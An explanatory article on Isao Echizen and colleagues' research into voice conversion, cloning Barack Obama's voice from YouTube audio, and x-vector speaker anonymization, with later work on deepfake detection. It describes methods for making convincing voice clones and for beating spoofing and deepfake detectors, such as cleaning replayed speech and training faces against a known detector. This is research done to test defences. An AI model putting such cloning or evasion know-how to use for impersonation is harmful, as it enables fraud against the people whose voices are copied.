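# Isao Echizen's co-authored research on voice conversion and speaker anonymization

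## Why the same researchers built voice imitation and voice protection

Isao Echizen is a Japanese researcher and professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. He works on media security, the study of how to tell genuine images, video and sound from forgeries and how to limit what they reveal about the people in them. In 2018 and 2019 he wrote several papers, with largely the same co-authors, about changing whose voice a recording seems to contain. Two are about imitating a particular person's voice, and another is about hiding a speaker's identity while keeping the words intelligible.

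Echizen came to speech research from another field. His laboratory's profile page, *越前 功*, lists a degree in applied physics, ten years at a Hitachi research laboratory and a move to NII in 2007. Since July 2021 he has also directed the institute's Global Research Center for Synthetic Media. Much of the speech expertise came from his NII colleague Junichi Yamagishi. In his lecture slides on the misuse of cloned voices, *音声生成AI・ボイスクローンの悪用対策*, Yamagishi (2025) divides his career into about ten years of speech synthesis and about ten of voice security and privacy. At the University of Edinburgh, he worked on automating voice cloning and made clones of a thousand people. While there, between 2011 and 2013, he noticed that an attacker could use such clones too.

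The joint papers have different lead authors. Fuming Fang is first author of both the 2018 voice converter and the 2019 anonymizer. Jaime Lorenzo-Trueba is first author of the 2018 attempt to clone Barack Obama's voice from online recordings. Echizen is first author of *Generation and Detection of Media Clones* (2021), a survey with Babaguchi and colleagues that summarizes the two 2018 studies along with work on faces, body motion and handwriting. *Pioneering research and social implementation to prevent the spread of fake media*, an award citation from IEICE, Japan's electronics and communications engineering society, lists the anonymizer's seven authors as Fang, Xin Wang, Yamagishi, Echizen, Todisco, Evans and Bonastre. When Echizen won a prize in 2026, he attributed the achievement partly to his students, staff and outside collaborators, according to the National Institute of Informatics'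 announcement, *Professor Isao Echizen receives the 58th Ichimura Prize in Science*.

### What a voice gives away

Several features of a voice identify the speaker. The vocal folds vibrate at a certain rate, the fundamental frequency (F0), which listeners hear as pitch. The throat, mouth and nose then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, in a pattern that depends on their size and shape. Speakers also differ in habits such as accent and pace. Because little of this matters for understanding the words, two people can say the same sentence and still be easy to tell apart, and a computer can, up to a point, make speech sound like a different person without changing the words.

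Voice conversion modifies a recording of one person so that the same words seem to come from a specific other person. Text-to-speech synthesis, which the Obama study used, starts from written text and needs no recording of the sentence.

Speaker anonymization changes a recording so that nobody can recognize the speaker but the words stay intelligible. The output still has to sound like somebody. Babaguchi, Echizen and colleagues (2021) observed in *Preventing Fake Information Generation Against Media Clone Attacks* that existing methods mainly turn the speaker's identity into someone else's. The 2019 anonymizer, for instance, substitutes an average of several strangers' voices. The plainest reason the same researchers built both technologies is that an anonymizer is more or less a voice converter without a particular target speaker, so a team that can build a good converter has most of what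 it needs to build an anonymizer.

Researchers usually test whether a speaker is really hidden with speaker verification, the automatic check of whether a recording comes from a claimed person who enrolled earlier, such as a bank customer on the phone. The system computes a similarity score between the new recording and the enrolled voice, and accepts the speaker if the score clears a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine speakers rejected. A perfect verifier has an EER of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%.

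A bank wants its speaker verifier to have a low EER, but someone trying to stay anonymous wants a high one, because to them the verifier is an attacker. An EER applies only to the verifier tested. A better verifier, or one whose builders know how the anonymizer works, may still recognize the speaker.

Nor does a high EER mean much alone. Pure silence would hide the speaker perfectly. So researchers also measure what is left of the speech, and for the words they commonly use the word error rate (WER), which they get by running a speech recognizer on the recording and comparing its transcript with what the speaker said:

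WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words spoken

If someone says "meet me at the station" and the recognizer returns "meet me at station", it has deleted one word out of five, so the word error rate (WER) is 20%. To measure how the speech sounds, researchers ask listeners to rate each recording from 1 to 5, either for naturalness or for likeness to a given speaker. The average rating is the mean opinion score (MOS).

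### Hiding a speaker with noise

An early project by Echizen and Yamagishi shows how these measures conflict. *Investigation of privacy-preserving sounds to degrade automatic speaker verification performance* (Hashimoto, Yamagishi and Echizen, 2015) addresses a fairly common situation in which someone shares a recording of a person's speech without permission, and speaker recognition then reveals who was speaking. The speaker has no control over the recording and may not know it exists. The three researchers therefore proposed adding a sound to the surroundings that would degrade speaker verification in any recording made there but still let people talk to each other.

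Hashimoto and colleagues experimented with white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, filtered to leave only a chosen band. For each sound, they tested how well a verifier still worked and estimated the intelligibility of the speech with an objective measure, not by asking listeners. Adding the noise changed both, but they found that an appropriate sound could protect privacy by making the verifier work less well without making the speech harder to understand.

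A noise can make a speaker verifier less accurate without hiding the speaker. Even if it raised the equal error rate (EER) tenfold, from 2% to 20%, the verifier would still be right four times out of five at the EER threshold, for both genuine speakers and impostors.

An average can also hide differences between speakers. The same 20% could come from a group in which the noise made the verifier fail for some speakers and had no effect for others. The system would then give those others no protection even though its average looked good, which would be a serious problem for a privacy tool.

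Playing noise in a room is a crude form of protection because the people there still need to be able to hold a conversation. Software that edits a recording before its owner shares it can alter the sound far more freely, and the 2019 anonymizer works this way. But it doesn't protect speakers when a stranger holds the recorder, which is the situation the noise was meant for.

### Alice, Bob and Eve

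In 2016 the research widened from hiding speakers' identities to stopping fakes of people in general. Noboru Babaguchi, then at Osaka University, headed a new project called Media Clone, with Echizen as co-leader and Yamagishi as a collaborating researcher. The project used "media clone" to mean a fabricated but realistic replica of a real voice, face, moving body or piece of text. Babaguchi and colleagues had in mind cases such as telephone fraud, in which a criminal imitates someone's voice to get money from family or friends, and they pointed out that a closer imitation makes the fraud more likely to succeed.

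The researchers describe the threat using three characters whose names come from cryptography. Alice sends real video or audio to Bob. Eve, an attacker, secretly collects information about Alice, such as her biometric traits, private life or surroundings. Eve uses this information to fabricate clones of Alice's media and sends them to Bob to deceive him.

Alice and Bob need different defenses. Alice needs to keep usable material out of Eve's hands, while Bob needs some way to recognize a clone when it arrives. And it is hard to design either defense without knowing how good a clone Eve can make from what she has collected. The project's five themes follow fairly directly:

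- **A.** Protect private, biological and environmental information, so that nobody can make fakes from it.
- **B.** Find out how well one can generate clones of sound, images and text.
- **C.** Build a shield that recognizes clones.
- **D.** Model a communication system that people can trust despite such attacks.
- **E.** Test all this by experiment, including regular contests between spoofing and anti-spoofing.

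The anonymizer belongs to theme A, while the voice converter and the Obama study belong to theme B. Theme B is the awkward one because it involves producing fakes in a project meant to counter them. The argument for doing so is that a defense tested only against weak attacks may be much worse than it looks.

Two of the project's own experiments support this. One concerned playback attacks, in which an attacker records somebody's voice and plays it to a verification system. Replayed speech has the owner's real vocal traits, so verification alone will not stop it. Designers therefore add a spoofing countermeasure, a detector that separates live human speech from synthetic, converted or replayed speech. Replaying adds noise and echo, and Babaguchi and colleagues tested what would happen if the attacker cleaned the stolen speech first. They took genuine recordings from a 2017 spoofing-detection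 contest, kept half as they were and replayed the other half, with and without cleaning by a neural network. Here a higher EER means that the detector more often confuses live and replayed speech, which helps the attacker. The researchers had to build the attack to learn how much cleaning would help, and the gain was modest. Cleaning made the EER 4–10% higher for the contest's baseline detector and 1–2% higher for its best one.

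Echizen and colleagues trained a network to make computer-generated faces look more natural, and the share that one published detector caught fell from 100% to 0.19%. The team had built its training around that detector's algorithm, so two other detectors are a fairer test of the attack. The share caught fell from 100% to 0.49% with one and from 99.2% to 48.9% with the other.

Yamagishi organized his project VoicePersonae around this kind of contest. The project ran from 2018 to 2023, with Echizen as a participant, and covered both voice cloning and voice protection. Its researchers split into an offensive and a defensive side and competed, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan* (2025). IEICE describes using voice identity and protecting it as "conflicting goals". The goals conflict in how people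 use the technology, but in the laboratory each side supplied the other with test material, and some researchers worked on both. Wang (2026), in *Progress of Speech Generative AI and Countermeasures against Speech Deepfake*, lists speech synthesis, voice anonymization and deepfake detection as parts of his career.

### Echizen on the threat since then

In *Prof. ECHIZEN Isao and YAMAGISHI Junichi of NII and Prof. BABAGUCHI Noboru* (2025), an April award announcement from the National Institute of Informatics, Echizen says that he and his colleagues predicted the threat of AI-made fake media before deepfakes became a social issue, and have worked since then to prevent the creation and spread of such media. The dates support at least his main point, since Media Clone began in 2016 and he dates convincing AI-made fakes of people from 2018 in his own talk slides. The institute also claims that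 the group was among the first in the world to point out the danger, but this is harder to check and comes from its own press office.

Voice cloning has become more dangerous. In July 2026, JStories' *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (2026) reported NII's view that a convincing voice clone needs only a few seconds of audio. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, wrote that fake faces, voices and full-body performances improved during 2025 far more than even many experts expected. Protecting a voice is therefore much harder than it was in 2016. If an attacker needs only seconds of speech, anonymizing most of what a speaker posts does little good, because the attacker can clone the voice from one forgotten video or voicemail greeting.

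Echizen still works on both generating fakes and protecting people from them. The NII Shonan Meeting (2025) announced a public lecture by him for January 2026, with a title that translates roughly as "How can we protect ourselves from fakes? AI that creates versus AI that protects". The annual report on his current fake-media project, *インフォデミックを克服するソーシャル情報基盤技術* (Echizen, 2024), names fake video, audio and documents as the attacks to detect and block, but the first technical goal it lists is advanced methods of generating fakes. Some of the newer work concerns the people who see or hear the fakes. In a Jiji Press report republished by Inquirer Technology as *Japan advances technologies to combat disinformation* (2025), he said that a national effort against disinformation involved experts in cognitive science and experimental psychology as well as computer scientists.

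Echizen was more guarded about detection in a November 2024 talk, *インフォデミック時代におけるフェイクメディア克服の最前線* (Echizen, 2024). As an early case of harm, he cited a 2019 fraud in which criminals used a fake voice to pose as a company executive and steal money. He said that new ways of making fakes keep appearing, and that retraining a detector on them without losing accuracy on the old ones takes substantial resources. He also said that automatic detection should be transparent, but that forgers may use published training data and benchmarks to design fakes that evade it. That worry applies at least as strongly to published methods for making fakes, which theme B produced. Echizen saw some promise in watermarking AI-made content from the start, but said watermarks have problems too.

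## Converting and cloning voices without matched recordings

In the mid-2010s, researchers usually trained voice converters on parallel data, meaning recordings of two people reading the same sentences. Software aligns the two readings in short slices, and a neural network learns to turn each slice of one voice into the matching slice of the other. Parallel data is tedious to collect, and the software sometimes misaligns it. Someone who wants to imitate a stranger is also unlikely to have a recording of that person reading the required sentences.

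Nonparallel data, in which the two speakers say different things, is much easier to get. In *High-Quality Nonparallel Voice Conversion Based On Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Network* (2018), Fang and colleagues, including Yamagishi and Echizen, pointed out that it can come from YouTube videos, and that parallel data cannot exist for two people who speak different languages. But converters trained on nonparallel data usually performed worse, because nothing in the data shows which sounds correspond. Fang and colleagues tried to close this gap with CycleGAN, a method that computer-vision researchers had published in 2017 for translating between two collections of images. It could turn the zebras in a photograph into horses without training on matching pictures of the two animals.

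### Two generators and two discriminators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces artificial data, and a discriminator, which scores how real a piece of data looks. CycleGAN uses two of each. With X for the source speaker's speech and Y for the target speaker's, they are:

- **G**, a generator that converts X into Y.
- **F**, a generator that converts Y back into X.
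- **D_Y**, a discriminator that separates real target speech from the output of G.
- **D_X**, a discriminator that separates real source speech from the output of F.

Training adjusts all four networks using a loss, a number that measures how badly a network is doing. The adversarial loss concerns whose voice the speech resembles. For G and D_Y it is:

adversarial loss = average of log D_Y(y) + average of log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))

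Here x is a slice of source speech, y is a slice of target speech, and D_Y gives a score between 0 (fake) and 1 (real). Training pushes D_Y to raise this quantity and G to lower it. If D_Y gives a converted slice a score of 0.2, the second term is log 0.8, or about −0.22. If G improves until its output scores 0.7, the term falls to log 0.3, or about −1.20. F and D_X have a loss of the same form. Fang and colleagues noted that replacing the logarithms with squared errors makes training more stable.

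The adversarial loss does nothing to preserve the words. G could turn every sentence into some other sentence in a perfect imitation of the target's voice, and D_Y would have no grounds for a low score. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle loss, which compares each input with what comes back after a round trip through both generators:

cycle loss = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

A real slice of speech consists of many numbers, but this example uses one. If G converts x = 2.0 to 5.0 and F converts 5.0 back to 2.3, the cycle loss is the distance between 2.3 and 2.0, which is 0.3. The full loss is the sum of the two adversarial losses and the weighted cycle loss. Fang and colleagues used a weight of 10, so this error adds 3.0 to the full loss.

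The networks work on only part of the speech signal. The researchers first split each slice into several features and treated them differently:

- **The broad shape of the spectrum.** The first 25 of 49 numbers describing how energy is spread across frequencies (the mel-cepstrum) reflect both the sound being spoken and the speaker's identity. CycleGAN converts these.
- **The fine detail of the spectrum.** The researchers assumed that the other 24 numbers carry little information about the speaker, and copied them.
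- **Fundamental frequency (F0).** A simple formula shifts and stretches the source's pitch, on a logarithmic scale, until its average and spread match the target's.
- **Aperiodicity.** This is the noisy, breathy part of the voice. The researchers copied it because earlier work had found that it made little difference to who the speaker seemed to be.

A vocoder, a program that builds sound from such features, then produces the converted speech.

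### Did it beat parallel training?

Fang and colleagues tested the converter on one man and one woman from a Japanese speech database, with 200 training utterances from each. CycleGAN learned from different sentences for the two speakers. Two comparison systems had the advantage of parallel data: an ordinary GAN, and a converter adapted from Merlin, an open-source speech synthesis system from the University of Edinburgh. Each system converted 50 new sentences in both directions, and 110 online listeners rated the results for quality and for similarity to the target speaker. The mean opinion scores (MOS) were:

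| System | Direction | Quality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN (nonparallel) | Female to male | 2.89 | 2.53 |
| | Male to female | 2.50 | 1.76 |
| | Average | 2.69 | 2.15 |
| GAN (parallel) | Female to male | 2.20 | 2.26 |
| | Male to female | 2.51 | 1.79 |
| | Average | 2.36 | 2.02 |
| Merlin-based (parallel) | Female to male | 1.37 | 1.52 |
| | Male to female | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| | Average | 1.45 | 1.45 |

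CycleGAN performed better on average, and the differences were statistically significant. Fang and colleagues concluded that their study was the first to show a nonparallel method outperforming state-of-the-art parallel ones.

This is a strong claim for such a small test. CycleGAN's entire lead over the parallel GAN comes from converting the woman's voice into the man's. In the other direction the two systems are nearly tied, with the parallel GAN slightly ahead on both measures. Because the test used only one speaker of each sex, it can't show whether CycleGAN is better at producing male voices in general or just suited this particular man. Collecting 7,200 ratings makes the averages for this pair of speakers more precise, but doesn't show whether the result holds for other pairs.

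The researchers suggested two reasons for the weaker male-to-female results. The woman's pitch varied a lot over time, which a formula based on her overall average and spread cannot reproduce, and 25 spectral numbers may be too few for a female voice. They suggested that CycleGAN did better overall because it avoids alignment errors and can learn from any combination of slices. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not isolate these effects, since the parallel GAN also used a different training loss.

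The test showed that nonparallel training could compete with two particular parallel systems, but every average score was below 3, the middle of the scale, so it did not show that the converted speech was good.

### How a vowel can change at no cost

Fang and colleagues acknowledged that the cycle loss measures only what returns from the round trip, not what the speech sounded like in between. In the one-number example, if 5.0 is the correct conversion of 2.0 but G produces 9.0, the cycle loss is still zero as long as F has learned to turn 9.0 back into exactly 2.0. The correct conversion, which came back as 2.3, had a loss of 3.0.

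With speech, G can therefore turn one vowel into another as long as F reverses the change. D_Y may not detect the mistake either, because the wrong vowel can still sound like the target speaker. Fang and colleagues found that the vowel /a:/ sometimes came out as /I:/, and that in the worst case silence and speech were swapped. They could get a model that kept the words intact by choosing the right random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and the order of the training data. This fix is fragile, and a score from a well-chosen seed may overstate how well the method works, since another run on the same recordings could garble the words.

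Two researchers at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT had already proposed a better remedy. Kaneko and Kameoka (2017), in *Parallel-Data-Free Voice Conversion Using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, described a similar converter, CycleGAN-VC, in November 2017. They added an identity-mapping loss:

identity loss = average of |G(y) − y| + average of |F(x) − x|

G is meant to produce the target's voice, so it should leave input that is already in that voice unchanged. An input of 5.0 that comes out as 5.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, or 2.0 after Kaneko and Kameoka's weight of 5. This discourages vowel swaps indirectly. G has to keep the target's /a:/ as /a:/, and the source's /a:/ is a fairly similar sound, so it becomes harder for G to learn to turn the source's /a:/ into a different vowel. The loss doesn't rule out a swap, but it seems to have mattered a great deal. In a preliminary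 experiment without it, Kaneko and Kameoka found that the linguistic structure of the speech could collapse. They applied it only for the first 10,000 training steps, to start the networks in the right direction.

CycleGAN-VC also trained on stretches of 128 consecutive slices, about two-thirds of a second of speech, whereas Fang and colleagues drew individual slices at random. A discriminator given a longer stretch can penalize sounds in an implausible order, even if each sounds fine alone.

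Kaneko and Kameoka trained their converter, CycleGAN-VC, on 81 sentences per speaker, with no sentences shared between speakers. They compared it with an older statistical method that had parallel data and twice as many sentences. Nine listeners rated CycleGAN-VC as significantly more natural. It did better on similarity to the target speaker for a female-to-female pair and slightly worse for a female-to-male pair. Kaneko and Kameoka called the two methods comparable overall, a more careful conclusion than Fang and colleagues drew from their own mixed result a few months later.

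Scores from different papers can't be compared to see which converter was best. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) explains that listeners judge each sample partly by comparison with the others in the same test, so a 2.7 in one test may not mean the same as a 2.7 in another. He advises ignoring such comparisons altogether.

Neither converter came close to real speech. In *CycleGAN-VC2*, Kaneko, Kameoka and colleagues (2019) described the gap left by the original CycleGAN-VC as still large. They improved the losses and both types of network, and beat the original for every speaker pair. Other researchers dealt with the vowel problem more directly by using part of a speech recognizer to work out which sounds the source speaker was making, then generating those sounds in the target's voice. According to King, this approach generally performs best today,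 provided an accurate recognizer is available for the language.

### Cloning Barack Obama's voice from online recordings

The 2018 converter learned from clean recordings in a research database, but a real attacker would probably have to use whatever recordings were online. In *Can we steal your vocal identity from the Internet?*, Lorenzo-Trueba, Fang and colleagues (2018) tried this with Barack Obama's voice, which is easy to find and recognize.

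They did this for defensive reasons, in keeping with the Media Clone project's plan to find out how good fakes could get. Spoofing countermeasures had reached error rates close to zero on the standard 2015 test set, but the fakes in that set came from outdated methods and studio recordings. Lorenzo-Trueba and colleagues wanted to know whether future test sets should include modern fakes built from online audio.

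They collected a little over three hours of Obama's speeches and interviews, mostly from YouTube. Much of the audio was noisy or full of echo, so they trained another GAN to clean it. They trained it on speech from 28 British speakers, paired with copies degraded by noise, echo, both together, or cheap microphones in an office. Listeners then rated the cleaned Obama recordings, and their ratings showed that an automatic measure can be misleading. The network trained only on noisy speech improved the estimated signal-to-noise ratio most, from about 17 to 50 decibels, but the quality rating fell from 3.58 to 2.73. A network trained on all four kinds of damage reached only 38 decibels, but its quality rating was 3.41 and it raised the cleanliness rating from 2.42 to 3.40.

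The team then made fake Obama speech in two ways. For voice conversion, they used CycleGAN to convert the voice of a woman who spoke Japanese and English. For text-to-speech, they used a network that generates each slice of speech partly from the slice before, a design reused in the 2019 anonymizer. WaveNet, a neural vocoder, produced the final sound in both cases.

The fakes were poor imitations of Obama's voice. When 103 Japanese listeners rated similarity to Obama, his real recordings scored 4.70, the three conversion systems scored 1.55 or 1.56, and the three text-to-speech systems scored between 1.40 and 1.45. The researchers also used their vocoder to generate speech from features of real Obama recordings, without conversion, and this scored only 2.99. More than half of the drop from 4.70 to 1.56 therefore occurred without CycleGAN. The researchers suspected the noisy training data,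 because the same vocoder had worked well with clean speech.

The converter scored about 1.5 out of 5 whether the source speaker's training sentences were in Japanese or English. This suggests that CycleGAN can work across languages, but the evidence is weak because both scores are so low.

Existing countermeasures detected the fakes with few errors. One trained on the 2015 test set had an equal error rate (EER) of 2.3% or less on both the converted and the text-to-speech samples. The same type of detector, trained on stronger conversion attacks from a 2016 contest, had an EER of at most 1.1% and made no errors on the text-to-speech samples. Lorenzo-Trueba and colleagues thought that the cleaning, as well as the synthesis, had left audible traces. They could not yet recommend building the next generation of test data from online recordings. They did not test whether a speaker verifier would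 have accepted the fakes as Obama, so the study does not show how a system without a countermeasure would have performed.

The group had more success against detectors in its replay experiments, which Fang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2018) reported in *Transforming acoustic characteristics to deceive playback spoofing countermeasures of speaker verification systems*.

### Cloned voices in 2025 and 2026

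The Obama result is now out of date. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 people from just two recorded prompts each. Listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. They rarely did so for two real people with similar voices, so they weren't giving that answer to every pair. Other listeners, asked whether a single clip was real or AI-generated, correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

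In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned voices from about four minutes of speech, compared with the three hours used to clone Obama's voice. In one experiment, listeners labeled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had removed obvious flaws from both sets of recordings, as a careful fraudster might.

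Voice clones are somewhat better at sounding human than at sounding like a particular person. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected nearly 125,000 judgments on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners thought that a clone and a real recording came from the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of the same person and 26% for recordings of two different people. By this measure, the clones closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between a stranger's voice and the real one. The Obama study's ratings are not directly comparable, but its conversions fell far short of the real recordings.

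People may also be losing confidence in real speech. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech generators alongside real recordings. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong attribute this drop to growing skepticism. They may well be right, but the newer game also used newer collections of real recordings, so some of the drop could come from the clips. Another possible cause is that better fakes make real voices seem less real, even if people's general attitude hasn't changed. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners labeled the same real voices as human 81% of the time when the fakes were fairly obvious, but only 62% of the time when the fakes were good clones.

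Automatic detectors do better than people, at least in tests. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, though its accuracy fell to about 84% on one modern family of generators. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector with an equal error rate of 1.45% across 14 public test sets, the best result among public systems in July 2026. King notes that fakes from new kinds of generator remain the basic difficulty.

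A detector can have a respectable EER and still be useless in practice. The EER assumes the best threshold for the test recordings, which researchers can find only because they already know which ones are fake. Anyone using a detector in practice has to set the threshold beforehand. In an experiment in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026), a detector had an EER of 11.2% on recordings collected from the internet, but with the threshold carried over from an earlier benchmark, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech as fake. The low EERs in the Obama study assume the best threshold too, so they show that the fakes were easy to separate from real speech, but not that a detector already in use would have classified them correctly.

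## Hiding a speaker behind an averaged voice

An anonymizer replaces the speaker's voice with another one. If the new voice belongs to a real person, listeners may blame that person for what a stranger said. Srivastava, Tomashenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *Design Choices for X-vector Based Speaker Anonymization* that earlier anonymizers based on voice conversion usually picked a target at random from the people whose recordings had trained the system, and could not mix several people's voices into a new one.

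Fang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Speaker Anonymization Using X-vector and Neural Waveform Models*, proposed replacing a speaker's voice identity with a pseudo-speaker, an artificial identity that averages several people's voices. The researchers, who included Echizen, wanted to protect people who post recordings of themselves online. A stranger could clone the speaker's voice from these recordings to attack a speaker verification system, or use speaker recognition to search the internet for information about them.

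Their method relies on the assumption, which turned out to be partly true, that software can split speech into features that carry the words and features that carry the speaker's identity. Changing only the identity features would then hide the speaker and leave the words alone.

### From the original recording to the anonymized one

Suppose a woman wants to post a recording of herself saying "meet me at the station". The system extracts three kinds of information from it.

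The system gets the words from a speech recognizer, as a phoneme posteriorgram (PPG) rather than a transcript. A PPG lists the recognizer's estimate of the probability of each speech-sound class for every hundredth of a second. In the middle of "meet", a simplified PPG might give 80% to the correct vowel, 15% to the vowel in "mitt" and 5% to everything else. The real one has 1,944 classes because it distinguishes versions of the same sound that occur next to different sounds. A PPG keeps the timing of the speech and the recognizer's uncertainty, which a transcript would lose.

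These probabilities come from the recognizer's final layer, the softmax layer. Fang and colleagues also tried the output of the hidden layer just before it, which they also called a PPG even though it does not consist of probabilities. The choice between the two made a large difference to the results.

The system also measures the fundamental frequency (F0) every 5 milliseconds and leaves it unchanged. F0 can reveal a speaker's sex and age, but it carries intonation, which the researchers wanted to keep. They pointed out that speaker verifiers normally rely on the spectrum, not F0.

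The system represents a speaker's identity with an x-vector, a list of 512 numbers produced by a neural network that learned to identify which of several thousand people was speaking. The network's early layers process short stretches of sound, and a pooling layer then calculates the mean and variance of their output over the whole recording, so the x-vector is the same length for short and long clips. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but two recordings of the same person tend to have similar x-vectors even when the words differ. The system averages the x-vectors of a speaker's recordings to get one for the speaker.

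It then swaps this x-vector for a pseudo-speaker's and generates new speech in two steps:

1. A neural network called the acoustic model takes the PPG, the F0 and the new x-vector, and produces a mel-spectrogram, a map of sound energy by frequency and time. It generates one slice at a time, using the slices before it.
2. A neural source-filter model turns the mel-spectrogram into a waveform. It starts with a sine wave at the speaker's F0, which stands in for the vibrating vocal folds, and passes it through neural filters that shape the sound roughly as a throat and mouth would. The F0 and the new x-vector guide this step as well.

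Fang and colleagues trained both models on 13,600 utterances from 68 English speakers. The 2018 CycleGAN converter converted between one pair of speakers, whereas this system could in principle produce any voice that an x-vector describes. The PPG also specifies which sound the acoustic model should make, so the system is less likely to swap vowels as CycleGAN did, though only if the recognizer identifies the vowel correctly.

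### Choosing which voices to average

The researchers took their voices from VoxCeleb, a research collection of celebrities' speech from YouTube. It gave them a pool of 7,325 speakers, each with an x-vector. They tried three ways of choosing whom to average:

- **Nearest:** the 100, 200 or 300 people whose voices are most like the speaker's.
- **Random:** between 10 and 200 people picked at random.
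- **Similarity range:** people whose similarity to the speaker falls within a narrow band around a chosen value. This is meant to let the user control how different the new voice is.

To compare two x-vectors, u and v, they used the angle between them:

dissimilarity = 1 − cosine similarity = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A dissimilarity of 0 means the x-vectors point in the same direction, 1 means they are at right angles, and 2 means they point in opposite directions.

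A two-dimensional example shows why the similarity range gives only approximate control. Suppose an x-vector had two numbers instead of 512, the original speaker was at (1, 0), and the pool contained voices at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Each pool voice has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the speaker, so its dissimilarity is 0.4. If the user asks for a dissimilarity of 0.4, the system selects both. But their average is (0.6, 0), which points in the same direction as (1, 0), so the pseudo-speaker's dissimilarity is 0 and, by this measure, the original speaker is not hidden at all.

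This happens because the two voices differ from the speaker in opposite ways, so the differences cancel. With real x-vectors, the average will be close to the speaker if the selected voices lie evenly around the speaker, and about as far away as the user intended if they mostly differ from the speaker in the same way. For x-vectors of equal length and a target dissimilarity below 1, the average can be closer than intended but never farther. Fang and colleagues described the calculation as approximate. Srivastava and colleagues later warned that choosing the nearest or farthest voices can also produce a biased pseudo-speaker, at a different distance from the original than the user wanted.

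Averaging also makes pseudo-speakers resemble each other. In *Speaker Anonymization with Distribution-Preserving X-Vector Generation for the VoicePrivacy Challenge 2020*, Turner, Lovisotto and Martinovic (2020) examined a later version of the system that averaged 100 people at a time, and found that its pseudo-speakers had much more similar x-vectors than real people do. The 2019 results suggest the same effect. With the softmax PPG, pseudo-speakers made from ten random people had dissimilarities to the original speaker ranging from 0.17 to 0.60, but with 200 people the range narrowed to 0.26 to 0.48. If someone anonymized a recorded discussion this way, listeners might have trouble telling the participants apart.

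The finished speech may not have the pseudo-speaker's voice. Panariello, Todisco and Evans (2023), the last two of whom had worked on the 2019 anonymizer, studied systems with the same general design in *Vocoder drift in x-vector-based speaker anonymization*. They extracted a new x-vector from the anonymized speech and measured how far it was from the pseudo-speaker's. The pseudo-speakers were 1.2 to 1.3 away from the original speakers on the dissimilarity scale. With a neural source-filter model, the finished voices were 0.80 to 0.92 away from the pseudo-speakers, or about 70% of the distance that the x-vectors were supposed to move. The researchers called this vocoder drift.

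Panariello and colleagues also tested how much of the privacy came from each step. A verifier had an equal error rate (EER) of about 1% or less on the original x-vectors. The EER rose to between 2.5% and 5.6% on the pseudo-speakers' x-vectors, and to between 16.7% and 31.0% on x-vectors from the finished speech. They concluded that most of the anonymization came from drift. But their verifier compared pseudo-speakers with other pseudo-speakers, so the test measured whether it could still tell the speakers apart after the swap, not whether the new voices resembled the old ones. They also used a different speech recognizer and x-vector network from those of 2019. The result still suggests that researchers had focused too much on choosing voices and too little on the program that generates the sound.

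### How well did it work?

Fang and colleagues tested the system on 1,528 utterances from 11 American speakers. They chose Americans because both speech recognizers, one inside the anonymizer and one for evaluating it, had been trained on American English. They enrolled the speakers' original voices in the speaker verifier and used 19 other people as impostors.

| Measure | Original speech | Hidden-layer PPG | Softmax PPG |
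|---|---|---|---|
| EER, nearest voices | 2.04–2.52% | 9.56–12.23% | 19.74–25.05% |
| EER, random voices | 2.11% | 22.66–32.17% | 29.46–34.28% |
| WER, similarity range | 9.49% | about 10–30% | about 25–45% |

The anonymizer clearly made the verifier worse. But even the highest EER, 34.28%, is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the verifier was still right about two-thirds of the time at the threshold where that EER was measured. A bank's verifier, with its threshold set for ordinary speech, would probably reject a larger share of genuine speakers than the EER, because anonymization lowers their scores.

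Random voices hid the speakers better than the nearest voices did, as expected. Surprisingly, the nearest voices also worked, raising the EER roughly tenfold with the softmax PPG even though the system was designed to pick people who sounded like the original speaker. Some of the protection probably came from regenerating the speech, which fits the later finding about vocoder drift.

The softmax PPG hid the speakers better, but it also damaged the words more. The researchers suspected that the hidden layer kept more information about the speaker, which the acoustic model could then use. With the softmax PPG, the word error rate was at least 25% and sometimes nearly 50%. The evaluation's speech recognizer caused some of these errors, since it also made mistakes on the original speech, but most of the increase must come from the anonymizer.

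Fang and colleagues blamed inaccurate PPGs, which could mislead the acoustic model during both training and speech generation. They also found that the WER was higher when the dissimilarity exceeded 0.4. Since this setting is supposed to change only the voice, they concluded that the system had not fully separated the speaker's identity from the words. In their 2021 survey of the Media Clone project, Babaguchi and colleagues wrote that anonymization "somewhat changed" the linguistic content, which understates these error rates. They added that the team had since improved the recognizer, used more training data and published the code.

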